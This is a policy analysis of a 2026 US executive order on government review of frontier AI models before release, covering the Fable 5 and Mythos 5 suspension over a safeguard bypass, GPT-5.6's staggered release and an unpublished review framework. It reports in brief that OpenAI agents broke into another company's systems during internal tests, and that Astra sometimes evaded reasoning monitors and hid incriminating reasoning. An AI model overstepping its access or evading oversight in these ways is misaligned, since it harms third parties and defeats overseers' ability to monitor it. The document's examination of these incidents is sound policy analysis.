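The order does not specify what agencies should do with their 30 days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the aim is to let officials find and address vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. But the deadlines for defensive work ran from the date of the order, even if no developer had handed over a model, so agencies could do much of that work without early access.

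Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. Developers gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards. The order added a suggested period, a leading role for the NSA and a stage for trusted partners.

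### Ninety days or thirty

Under an earlier draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the government would have asked for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Another explanation in the press was that too few chief executives could attend.

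WIRED reports that AI companies had also called 90 days too burdensome. But executives at several of the largest firms told the White House that it could not put off an order forever, and Trump signed once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. The revision changed little else of substance. The draft already contained the ban on compulsory licensing, so the revision did little to address Sacks's fear that the scheme would become mandatory.

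The case for 90 days is that thorough testing and repair take time. PPC Land pointed out that the longer window would have given the NSA and CISA substantial time to probe models before they reached the market. Thirty days is slightly more than the 20 working days in the European Union's code of practice, and longer than most outside testers had been getting. It may be enough to run existing tests, but it is short for designing new ones. It is also much shorter than the three months Moody's gives as typical for patching exploited flaws.

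The main argument for a 30-day review is that the industry moves fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around 23 April and GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about 77 days later, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases. A developer is also less likely to volunteer for a review that delays its release by a whole product cycle.

Commey's formula gives some idea of how much the extra 60 days might help defenders. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a given defender has about a 3.4 per cent chance of finishing in time with a 30-day delay and a 7.4 per cent chance with 90 days. These rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes that defenders can start work on the first day. Under the order, only the government has the model at first, so a hospital or utility would gain less unless officials passed on what they found.

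### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the less restricted version for Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

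The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and argued that such a narrow failure did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It said new releases would practically stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

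Anthropic mainly objected that Fable 5 had given the researchers no unusual help. It later reported that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could check the comparison.

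The government has explained its decision only in general terms. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". That explains why he lifted the controls better than it explains why he imposed them. Officials may have had other evidence that they kept secret. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, which led some critics to suspect a political motive. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, mentions that fight but concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

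On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

### What the 19 days produced

The most concrete result was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If accurate, this makes the suspension harder to justify.

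Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability | Other available tools can do the same | Speeds up even an expert's work considerably |
| Breadth | Helps with a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Needs skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
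| Ease of discovery | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

Such a scale could have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one failure mattered. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But the proposal doesn't give governments a threshold score for suspension, so someone still has to set one. OpenAI was still working with other companies on a common rating system in September.

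Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to support the testers, computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also agreed to join the clearinghouse. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks discussing the approach behind the order.

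Anthropic could also have trained the classifier without suspending the model, because it offered Fable 5 as an online service and could update the safeguards after release. But the suspension prevented people from using the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the fix, and it probably made the fix more urgent.

More testing before release might not have prevented the episode. Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would remain. The dispute was about how to respond to this kind of failure, which everyone should have expected.

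### What defenders lost

The suspension covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to partners who used it for defence. Some American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. In the race that Landolt and colleagues model, the suspension corresponds to the defender losing the newest model while the attacker still doesn't have it, which is enough to put the attacker ahead.

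The loss was smaller for defenders who could return to an older model, since Anthropic kept all its other models running. Public users of Fable 5 lost little help with security work because the model's safeguards already blocked most of it. Anthropic did not estimate how many repairs the suspension delayed.

The suspension may also have made companies less willing to rely on American models. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of services that can disappear after launch. In the same article, Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI defended returning Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations as the right way to use such a model.

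### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a small group instead. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied and gave the model to around 20 companies.

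According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the normal way to release models. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after 13 days.

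The whole 13 days can count as the government's delay, because it is unusually clear what the developer would otherwise have done. It is much harder to tell what the delay achieved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, describes the testing but gives no findings and mentions no resulting change to the model.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release a model and that the government neither requires nor grants permission. The official is formally correct, since the order bars compulsory clearance. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. The order does not mention export controls, but the government showed in June that it was willing to use them on a released model,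 which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate before release even if nobody threatens them.

### Rules that the public cannot read

The White House presented the voluntary scheme to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported an official's statement that the government does not have to broadcast information just because it is unclassified. Outsiders know about the scheme mostly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

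Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor that risk. Officials want to review versions as close to release as possible. GPT-4's outside testers never had the final model. Reviewing a later version avoids that problem but leaves less time to fix what testers find. During the review, the developer must store the model securely, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

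The limit on employees' use of unreleased models is new among these cases. Most release delays protect the public from misuse by people outside the company, while the developer keeps using the model. But a model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal tests in 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that many earlier proposals had overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models.

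The scheme leaves out open-weight models, so it does not slow the Chinese open models that follow a few months behind. The exemption may spare smaller developers a burden, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Several critics want the rules published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. It is reasonable to keep some test details secret,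 because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what to look for. That reasoning doesn't apply to the length of a review or the names of the models reviewed.

### What the testing has yielded since August

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The official record therefore does not show which models of late 2026 were reviewed, or for how long.

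The best-documented delay after the order was voluntary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

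In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but not enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore added filters around the model, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions.

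OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially restricted its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The delay gave OpenAI time to add monitors, but Astra was also better at getting past some of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes could. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning.

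OpenAI had said beforehand that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview gives any findings from those agencies, so they don't show that the government's review led to the improvements.

The companies' public accounts, including *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 suspension, also contain no example of an agency or utility that used early access to repair a system. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could use GPT-5.6 for government work by 4 August. By then, the public had had the model for almost four weeks. To show that the window helps defenders, the clearinghouse would need to report how many flaws it found with unreleased models and how many repairs users installed before the release.

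ITPro reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. Conner also lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic's decision is connected to closer cooperation with Washington.

Anthropic also agreed to let specialists from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company and monitor how it develops its models, according to ITPro. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem months before a finished model reaches the government, while there is still time to change the training. They could also watch how employees use unreleased models, which a tester who arrives for the last 30 days would mostly miss.
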